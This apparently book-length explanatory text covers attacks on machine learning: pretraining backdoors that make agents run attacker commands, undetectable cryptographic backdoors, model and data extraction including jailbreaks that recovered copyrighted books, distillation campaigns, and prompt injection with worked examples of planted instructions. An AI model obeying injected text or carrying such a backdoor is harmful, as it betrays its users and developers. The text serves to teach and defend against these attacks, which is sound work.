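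The gibberish experiment also stopped before the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, so it could not show whether the backdoor would survive it. The fine-tuning experiment did involve harmful answers, but it assumed the attacker had access to data that developers usually guard more closely than web text.

Hu and colleagues later tested a much more dangerous behavior, in which an agent runs a command chosen by the attacker on the user's machine. They planted the backdoor in the pretraining data and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. With the naturally occurring trigger and 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion, and 13.1%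 for one with 0.6 billion.

A pretraining backdoor can therefore lead to serious harm, but this one needed far more than 250 documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it used roughly 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, success with a rare string as the trigger fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, though each result came from a single training run. The two studies used different models and training data, so they don't show exactly how many more documents it takes to teach a model harmful commands than gibberish. They do suggest that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor.

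Clean training often weakens or disables backdoors, but Hu and colleagues' results show that a developer can't rely on it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of simple backdoors to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

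### When clean data strengthens a poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean examples made a poison much stronger, although one would expect them to dilute it or, at worst, make no difference.

The simplest case involves a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they later put the patch on other images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%.

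In the original data, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label "7", so the network could link the label to the digit's shape and ignore the patch. The clean images showed the same shapes with other labels, so only the patch could now explain why some were labeled "7".

Clarke and colleagues found similar behavior in a language model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when a particular name appeared in the prompt. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

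These experiments mostly used fine-tuning on small models, and the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data closely. In the German experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instruction data removed the effect. Even so, a company that tests a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then unknowingly create a backdoor by mixing it with its own clean data.

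### Checking data and inspecting models

Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A developer can then reject an image whose hash no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes. The check rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and can't detect content that was already malicious when the maintainer hashed it. For sites that anyone can edit, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying pages in random order or waiting long enough for moderators to undo vandalism.

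Filtering is meant to remove poisoned examples before training. One early method leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. This suits indiscriminate poisoning, but it can miss backdoor examples because they may not lower accuracy. Other filters remove examples that differ from the rest, and Vassilev and colleagues report that these filters work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

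Filtering is also difficult because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant. If 250 are enough and a filter catches 90% of those planted, an attacker who plants 500 fails because only 50 remain, but can succeed by planting 5,000, which leaves 500. Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. This order gives defenders an advantage if they know what to look for.

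Some defenses limit the damage without identifying the poison. A developer can split the training data into 100 separate parts, train a classifier on each and let them vote. Each planted example can affect only one classifier. If an input gets 70 votes for "spam" and 30 for "legitimate", 19 planted examples could at worst narrow the result to 51 to 49, so the answer is guaranteed to remain "spam". The method is much less attractive for large language models, because it would require training many models, each on a fraction of the text.

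Model inspection checks a trained model for backdoors. One approach searches for a small change that reliably makes the model give the same answer for many different inputs, since such a change may be the trigger. Another trains a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones, which can require thousands of example models. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most of these methods were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. They also cite a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if every photograph of a wolf in the training set has snow in it, a model may label other snowy photographs "wolf", as if an attacker had planted snow as a trigger.

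For agents, Hu and colleagues favor controls on what the model can do. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the agent must eventually run a command, and the surrounding software can block that command or ask a person to approve it. These controls don't protect against a backdoor whose harm is in the text of an answer.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

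Their first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a component that checks whether the details of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank can't forge a signature, so it has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This works for any model, but the guarantee holds only if the bank is limited to testing the model by sending it inputs. A bank that could read the parameters might notice the signature checker.

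The second construction withstands full inspection of the parameters and the training data. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. Telling the tampered numbers from genuinely random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two specific, fairly simple kinds of model, not for neural networks in general.

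Both constructions assume a malicious trainer, a much more powerful attacker than someone who posts documents online. Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that when an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn which inputs count as triggers by running the same training process. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to install, because the training process has to learn it from the poisoned examples.

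Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule and does not cover detecting the backdoor. It assumes that the defender can read the model's parameters and has a representative set of triggered inputs, both of which defenders usually lack. However, it rules out the worst case for this type of poisoning, in which a defender with many triggered inputs still could not work out the rule.

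A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company followed the agreed algorithm. This works if the bank is only renting computing power, but not if it relies on the company's expertise to design the training. The bank could also train the model further, but the signature backdoor can be built to survive this. Finally, the bank could add random noise to each application before the model processes it, which would disrupt the company's tiny changes. But the bank would need to know how large those changes could be, and a company that knew how much noise to expect could design the backdoor to withstand it.

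## Extraction of models and of training data

Evasion and poisoning make a model misbehave. Extraction leaves the model working normally and takes something from it, and researchers use the word for two different kinds of theft. In model extraction, the attacker learns a model's parameters, structure or behavior from its outputs. In training-data extraction, the attacker recovers pieces of the data the model learned from. The first mainly harms the company that built the model, and the second harms the people whose writing or records it was trained on. (Attackers can also get an assistant to reveal hidden instructions or private files, but the assistant reads those in use and has not learned them.)

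### Three ways to copy a model

Someone who copies a model may want its exact parameters, different parameters that give the same outputs, or just a model that is good at the same tasks.

Some simple models give up their exact parameters easily. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first model-stealing attacks to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 attacked several online prediction services that ran logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks. A logistic regression adds up weighted features, like the spam filters described earlier, and converts the total into a probability p. Anyone who receives p can reverse the conversion:

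ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The attacker chose the features x and can calculate the left side, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant b. A model with 100 features has 101 unknowns, so 101 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. If the service returned only a label, each answer would reveal at most one bit, and the attacker would need many more queries.

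Exact extraction is impossible for neural networks in general, according to Jagielski and colleagues, as cited by Vassilev and colleagues. One reason is that two units in the same layer can be swapped, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, so its outputs can't reveal which arrangement the owner has. Because both arrangements work equally well, an attacker's realistic goal is a functionally equivalent model. Jagielski and colleagues showed that extracting even this is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network, though an attacker may still succeed against a particular one.

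The third approach is to train an imitation. Write f for the original model and g for the copy. The attacker collects the original's answers to n inputs and trains g to make this sum small:

ℓ(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(g(xₙ), f(xₙ))

To extract a model, an attacker trains a copy in the usual way, but uses the original model's answers to queries in place of correct labels. The copy can have a different size and design. It tends to behave like the original on inputs similar to the queries, including where the original is wrong, but may behave quite differently elsewhere.

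Vassilev and colleagues also include attacks that use side channels, such as the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off while it runs a model. These attacks fit the definition of model extraction only loosely, because the attacker measures the hardware and may not need the model's outputs.

A copy is often a means to something else, such as preparing adversarial examples that transfer to the original.

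### Recovering one layer of a commercial language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that the algebra used to extract a logistic regression can also extract one layer of a large language model, although such models had seemed far too complicated for it. The attack required only the access that an ordinary paying customer has.

The last layer of a language model takes a list of internal numbers, called the hidden state, and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If h is the hidden state, W is the layer's matrix of parameters and z is the list of scores, then:

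z = W × h

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the hidden state has 1,024 numbers. Each list of scores is 50,000 numbers long but is a mixture of the same 1,024 columns of W. Someone who collects 3,000 lists will find that only 1,024 are independent and the rest are combinations of those. That count is the size of the hidden state, which companies often keep secret.

The same calculation also recovers W, but only up to a linear change of basis, as *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains. For any invertible matrix A, the pair W × A and A⁻¹ × h gives the same scores as W and h, so an attacker can't use the scores to tell which pair the model uses. This is a larger version of the ambiguity created by swapping the two units.

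For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to such a change of basis, and confirmed that their hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the size of the hidden state and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

The attack did not produce a working copy of any of these models. The final layer only converts the result of all the earlier layers into scores, and it can't produce a sentence without them. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* examines the layer beneath and concludes that the obstacle to extracting it is how its parameters affect what a customer can observe, not simply that researchers have overlooked a method. The attack proved that a commercial interface can leak precise information about a model's parameters,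 but it is a poor way to steal a model's abilities.

### Copying through outputs

Imitation is a much better way to copy a model, and it needs no access to the parameters. The method, called distillation, trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes this authorized use from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use.

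In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models this way. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its reply, and that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

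The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are far larger. This report describes campaigns by seven laboratories and gives totals for five of them:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
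| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Some of this copying also exposed customers' data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies for training. The requests contained sensitive material, including live passwords, from people who thought they were using a different company's model.

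Other companies and the US government reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation, according to Just Security. In an April memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House blamed foreign entities "principally based in China". In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory about large-scale distillation. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

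This evidence comes from the companies whose models the rivals copied and from a government that regards those rivals as a strategic threat. It is detailed enough to make large-scale copying very likely. But a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much of a student model's ability came from them, and such counts fall well short of establishing the agencies' claim about the "core" of a company's strategy. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the Chinese government warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

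The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers. Developers usually hide these traces or show customers only a summary. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes tests in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and security tasks. Students that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries.

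Developers say that their defenses are improving. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the developers ran these attacks themselves, and a distiller can also avoid the defenses by buying transcripts, since closing an account does not recover conversations that have already been sold. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought exchanges from data vendors, who had got them from services that resell access to Claude.

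Another defense is to make the outputs less useful for training a student model. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, alter reasoning traces so that a student model learns less from them, or so that they carry a watermark. The three US agencies likewise recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get altered answers without knowing it.

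Hiding the reasoning has a drawback for everyone else too. O'Shei objects that customers pay for those tokens and need them in order to notice when an automated process is going wrong. He concedes that the traces aren't always reliable, but says they often give the first sign of trouble.

### When copying is an attack

Distillation uses the same training calculation whether or not the teacher model's owner has agreed to it, so the calculation can't be used to tell whether it is an attack. A single query is rarely enough to tell either. Anthropic describes a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which would look normal from one customer. It became evidence of distillation when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

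The two companies' definitions also differ. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for unauthorized, covert, industrial-scale campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, requires only that the use be systematic and unauthorized. If a small company openly trained a product on a few thousand ChatGPT answers, against the terms of service, this might fall under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the wider dispute as a disagreement over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

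It helps to separate three kinds of conduct that often occur together:

- **Fraudulent access.** Opening accounts with stolen cards or false identities is clearly wrongdoing, but of a conventional kind. It would be fraud if the service sold train tickets.
- **Getting past a technical restriction.** OpenAI says that the operators it caught broke no encryption and entered no database. They manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that the system was designed to withhold. This is an attack on machine learning in the full sense, because it exploits how the model responds to its input.
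- **Training on ordinary answers.** A customer with an honest account who trains a rival model on the answers may break a contract. The service has worked exactly as intended, and no technical restriction has failed.

The last case is still model extraction, in that someone has learned a model's behavior from its outputs. Whether it is an attack depends on the owner's terms, just as misuse enablement depends on each developer's restrictions. The word "attack" fits Alibaba's alleged campaign, which combined all three, much better than it fits the small company. A laboratory that only buys transcripts is harder to classify, since it may never query the teacher model.

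Copying a model also raises a safety concern. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both warn that a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because a student learns only what its training examples show, and someone who collects answers to coding problems will collect few refusals. Authorized distillation carries the same risk if the developer doesn't add safeguards to the student.

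### Memorization and four ways to expose data

A model can also reveal its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes memorization as the encoding of specific training data in a model's parameters, so that someone can later recover information about it from the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Feldman that, for some kinds of data, a model must memorize labels to be nearly as accurate as possible. For instance, if a dataset contains only one example of a rare disease, a model practically has to memorize that case.

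Attacks on training data differ in how much they recover:

| Attack | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | Actual pieces of the training data, such as a page of a book |
| Reconstruction | An individual's record, worked out from published statistics or a model |
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data |
| Property inference | A fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a condition |

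Reconstructing individual records from aggregate statistics is older than modern machine learning. Suppose a company reports that its ten employees earn $60,000 on average. One leaves, and the company reports an average of $58,000 for the remaining nine. Total pay fell from $600,000 to $522,000, so the person who left earned $78,000, although neither report listed individual salaries. Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker can recover individual records from enough such statistics, and later researchers greatly reduced the number of queries required.

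Reconstruction attacks on a classifier often yield something less exact. Vassilev and colleagues describe model inversion, which produces a typical example of a class. Model inversion of a face recognition system might produce a face that resembles a particular employee, but it can't directly recover any photograph from the training set. Stronger attacks recover training examples, though some assume that the attacker already has all the other examples or the model's parameters.

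Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in a model's training data, but that can be enough to do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, someone who learns that a neighbor's record was in the training set also learns the neighbor's diagnosis.

Successfully extracting a record also shows that it was in the training data, because a model can't memorize a record it wasn't trained on. But a model may show faint signs of having been trained on a record without being able to reproduce any of it.

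### How much text models reproduce

The standard test for memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. The range is wide partly because models differ and partly because they are more likely to memorize repeated text.

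*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how repetition of a passage in the training data affects whether recent open models reproduce it. It tested each model on about 1,000 passages and counted how often each passage occurred in the training data. The table shows how often a model continued a passage exactly, with the number of passages in brackets. Comma and DFM were tested on passages from the same collection.

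| Model | Passage occurs once | 2 to 9 times | 10 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| OLMo 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

For Comma, the 26 most repeated passages produced well over half of all the exact continuations. The figures for those passages are imprecise because there are so few, and repetition had a smaller effect in OLMo 3. Even so, Comma's average rate of about 2% combines most passages, which were rarely reproduced word for word, with a few that had about an even chance of it.

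Exact matches can also occur by chance. Almost any model will complete a common phrase, even in a document it has not seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares training text with similar text that the model has not seen. On Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings from unseen text about 24% as often as endings from its training text. A substantial share of 10-token matches are therefore not memorization. Longer matches are much better evidence, since few 50-token passages are that predictable.

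Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to converse and to refuse some requests for copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models with only query access. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If that worked, they kept asking for more. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

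| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of four books from Claude, including two still in copyright. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many jailbreak attempts as Claude and then refused to continue after the first chapter.

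These results are close to worst cases. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized heavily, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results. All four models have since been superseded. But the experiment does show that commercial safeguards do not always prevent extraction of long texts. The method still worked on some of the systems when the researchers checked again in December 2025, after giving the companies 90 days' notice.

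The result also matters in court. Ahmed and colleagues note that judges in two US copyright cases about training found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court, in a ruling under appeal, held that text memorized inside a model can itself be an infringing copy.

Refusals can hide memorized text without removing it, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has memorized nothing. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on new data, which weakened its usual behavior, and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. According to the paper, fine-tuning could very plausibly expose much more memorized text in leading models, though that remains a prediction.

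### Testing for membership

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, and the simplest membership test uses this. The attacker measures the loss on a record and guesses "member" if it falls below a fixed threshold. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that this test can fail because some records are easy for any model, even one that wasn't trained on them.

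Suppose models have a loss of about 0.5 on a well-known proverb whether or not they trained on it. On an unusual hospital note, their loss is about 2 if they trained on it and about 4 if they didn't. An attacker measures the target model's loss as 0.5 on the proverb and 2.1 on the note. A test that flags text with a loss below 1 as training data will flag the proverb, even though its loss is no evidence either way, and miss the note, which was very probably in the training data.

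A stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, corrects for this. The attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target, some with the record and some without it, and sees how each group scores the record. The test then compares two likelihoods:

(likelihood of the target's score if the record was a member) ÷ (likelihood if it was not)

The ratio is near 1 for the proverb and high for the note. But LiRA can require hundreds of shadow models, and nobody can afford to train that many copies of a leading language model.

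Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled LiRA to models with up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attack had limited success, with an AUC below 0.7 under practical conditions. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing would score 0.5. The largest commercial models are far bigger, and these results don't show whether they leak more or less.

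### Why error rates matter

A membership test can look excellent in a laboratory and still be useless for searching a large database. Imagine a test that catches 10% of members and wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. The attacker runs it on a million records, of which 1,000 were in the training data:

- True hits: 1,000 × 10% = 100
- False hits: 999,000 × 0.1% = 999

Only 100 of the 1,099 flagged records, or about 9%, are members. If half of the million records had been members, the same test would have flagged 50,000 members and 500 non-members, and 99% of its flags would have been correct.

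A flag multiplies the odds that a record is a member by the ratio of the test's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, which is 100 here. An attacker who starts with odds of 1 to 999 ends with odds of 100 to 999. But an attacker who already has good reason to suspect that a particular neighbor was in the hospital's dataset, and puts the odds at even, ends with odds of 100 to 1. The test is therefore more dangerous when the attacker has a specific target than when they are searching through a million strangers.

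*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found this effect in practice. LiRA's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, fell sharply from near perfect when members were rare and the developer had taken standard steps against overfitting. Those steps didn't reduce the models' accuracy. The paper still recommends LiRA for ranking records by risk, which can help a developer audit a model before release.

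### Differential privacy

Measures such as these make known attacks less successful, but a better attack may appear. Differential privacy limits every possible attack on a record, including those not yet invented, by requiring the training algorithm to behave in nearly the same way whether or not that record is in the training data.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training algorithm that makes some random choices. The algorithm is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

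P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

A small ε means strong privacy. This ε is unrelated to the one that limits pixel changes in evasion research. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

A survey about a crime illustrates differential privacy. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again and says "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. A guilty person says "yes" 75% of the time and an innocent one 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε, the measure of privacy loss, is ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves guilt or innocence, but the researcher can still estimate how common the crime is. DP-SGD, the most widely used method for training models with differential privacy, limits how far any one example can move the parameters and then adds random noise.

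The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S contain every model on which the attacker's test would flag a given record. The left side of the inequality is then the chance that the test flags the record when it is a member, and the right side contains the chance that the test flags it when it isn't:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and δ close to 0, a test that flags 0.1% of non-members can flag at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of members. In the example above, it would produce fewer than 3 true hits alongside 999 false ones. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows, and once ε passes about 4.6, it no longer rules out the original test, which flagged 10% of members.

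Vassilev and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for the 2020 census. At that value e^ε is about 330 million, so the formula limits this test's true-positive rate to 330,000. Since no rate can exceed 1, the bound does not restrict the test. It would restrict only a test that wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 330 million non-members.

The census figures may reveal far less about people than the bound allows, because it describes the worst case that the mathematics can't exclude. Organizations choose large values because smaller ones require more noise, which makes the results less accurate. To estimate real leakage, auditors plant artificial records called canaries in the training data and test whether they can detect them afterwards. The audit gives a lower limit on leakage that complements the theoretical upper limit, much as attacks and proofs together bound robust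 accuracy.

Differential privacy protects training records but not the model itself. Its guarantee still holds if someone copies the model, because any further processing of a differentially private result preserves it. A student model trained only on the answers of a differentially private teacher model therefore can't reveal more about the teacher's training records than the teacher could. The guarantee doesn't hide facts about groups, however. If a model learns that a third of a hospital's patients have diabetes, removing one patient hardly changes that, and researchers who tried to use differential privacy against property inference reported negative results.

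### When membership is unclear

Membership inference treats each record as either in the training data or not, but text from the web often doesn't fit that division. Suppose a developer leaves a newspaper article out of the training set, but copies from 40 other sites remain. The article is officially a non-member, so an attacker's test that flags it is counted as wrong, even though the test correctly detected that the model was trained on the text. The same problem arises with a copy that differs by one comma, or a novel that appears in the training data only through quotations.

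Duplicates also weaken differential privacy. If the guarantee covers one record and the same text appears in k records, the ε for that text becomes k × ε. With ε = 1, a membership test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can detect at most 0.27% of members. With five copies of each text, that limit rises to about 15%, and with ten there is effectively no limit. A developer can avoid this by finding all of a person's records, or all copies of a text, and treating them as one unit.

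Some researchers conclude that extracting a text from a model is unreliable evidence that the text was in the training data, because models can reproduce real text that was not explicitly there. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that a fair comparison with unseen text solves this problem, provided the model really hasn't seen that text. Ahmed and colleagues generally claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data, without saying which copy the model learned from or whether the whole book was included.

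That is enough to tell a novelist whether a model contains the book's wording, but not to prove that a company used a particular pirated file. The objection is much weaker for hospital notes and private messages, which seldom have 40 copies online, so the question of whether they were in the training data usually has a clear answer.

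## Prompt injection and how it differs from jailbreaking

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The model can then reveal private information that it did not learn in training, such as the mail in a user's inbox. The attacker may need only a web page or the victim's email address.

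### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter how to hijack a translation program built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The program's prompt contained instructions to translate the text that followed into French. Goodside supplied text with instructions to ignore this and write a taunt, and the model did. He then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model should translate it anyway, but the model still wrote the taunt. The Decoder remarked at the time that the trick took no programming knowledge and was easy to copy.

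The software developer Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He pointed out that companies were building products the same way, by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a customer typed and sending the result to the model as a single piece of text. Any such product might be open to the same trick.

An example soon followed on September 15, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Strangers got it to threaten to overthrow the president and to reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as Incident 352.

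In all of these cases, the attacker typed the text into the application. In *Not What You've Signed Up For*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described what they called indirect prompt injection, which has since become the main concern. Here the attacker plants the text in content that the model will later read for someone else, and so doesn't need to use the victim's application. The researchers demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat assistant, which could read the web page a user had open, and on applications they had built themselves.

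### A harmless injection, step by step

Suppose a user asks a browser assistant to summarize a web page with a lentil soup recipe. The recipe's author has added a sentence at the bottom of the page telling AI assistants to end any summary by calling this the best soup in the county.

1. The user types the request.
2. The assistant's software downloads the page and adds its text to the model's input, after the developer's system prompt and the user's request.
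3. The model writes an accurate summary of the recipe, then adds that the soup is the best in the county.
4. The user takes the last line for the assistant's own opinion.

The attacker here is the recipe's author, and the victim is the user, who has received an advertisement without knowing it. The author needed to control only one page. They had no access to the model or the user's account and don't know who the user is.

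The model's mistake was to obey the sentence. It was right to read it, since the user had asked about the page, and a good summary might even mention that the page contains an instruction for AI assistants to praise the soup.

To avoid that mistake, the model has to judge which parts of its single stream of input have authority. Grammar doesn't help much, because even a recipe consists largely of commands, which the model should not try to carry out.

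A rule that the model should never follow instructions in a document would be too strict. A user might ask an agent to install a program by following its manual. The agent then has to follow instructions a stranger wrote, but only those the installation requires. If the manual also includes a step to upload the user's photographs, the agent should ignore it. Whether the agent should follow instructions on a page depends on the user's request, so developers can't solve the problem by labeling the page in advance.

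People tried several simple remedies within days of Goodside's posts. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, in a standard data format, but someone else soon found a way around this. Others proposed using a second model to detect injections. Marco Buono replied with an example in which the injected text also contained instructions for the second model to report that nothing was wrong, which it did.

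In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted that he knew how to beat many other exploits but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. He hoped that developers would one day be able to send a model its instructions and its data separately. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two and still obeyed commands in the data field. By April 2023, Willison had come to think this solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are now built.

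### How a jailbreak differs

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get output that the model's developer has restricted, such as the novelist's violent scene in the discussion of misuse. The user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim.

| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | The user | A third party |
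| What the attacker overrides | The developer's restrictions on output | The application's instructions | The user's request |
| Usual victim | Outsiders or the developer | The company that runs the application | The user |
| Access needed | Query access | Query access | Control of something the model will read |

Jailbreaking and prompt injection need different defenses. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for malware because the request itself is harmful. An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, and be an attack only because it comes from a stranger instead of the user. A model that refuses every harmful request could therefore still follow injected instructions, and training it to ignore commands in web pages wouldn't necessarily stop it from helping its user write malware.

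In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison said that people often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Jailbreaking targets moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, while prompt injection targets security, which stops an attacker from making the model leak private data or misuse its tools. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page may have to defeat both if the model would refuse that instruction even from its user.

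Authors disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues count a user's override of an application's instructions as direct prompt injection and list the indirect form separately. Their index puts only the direct form under misuse, which makes sense because misuse normally starts with the user. A message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection if the restriction it overcomes is written in the system prompt.

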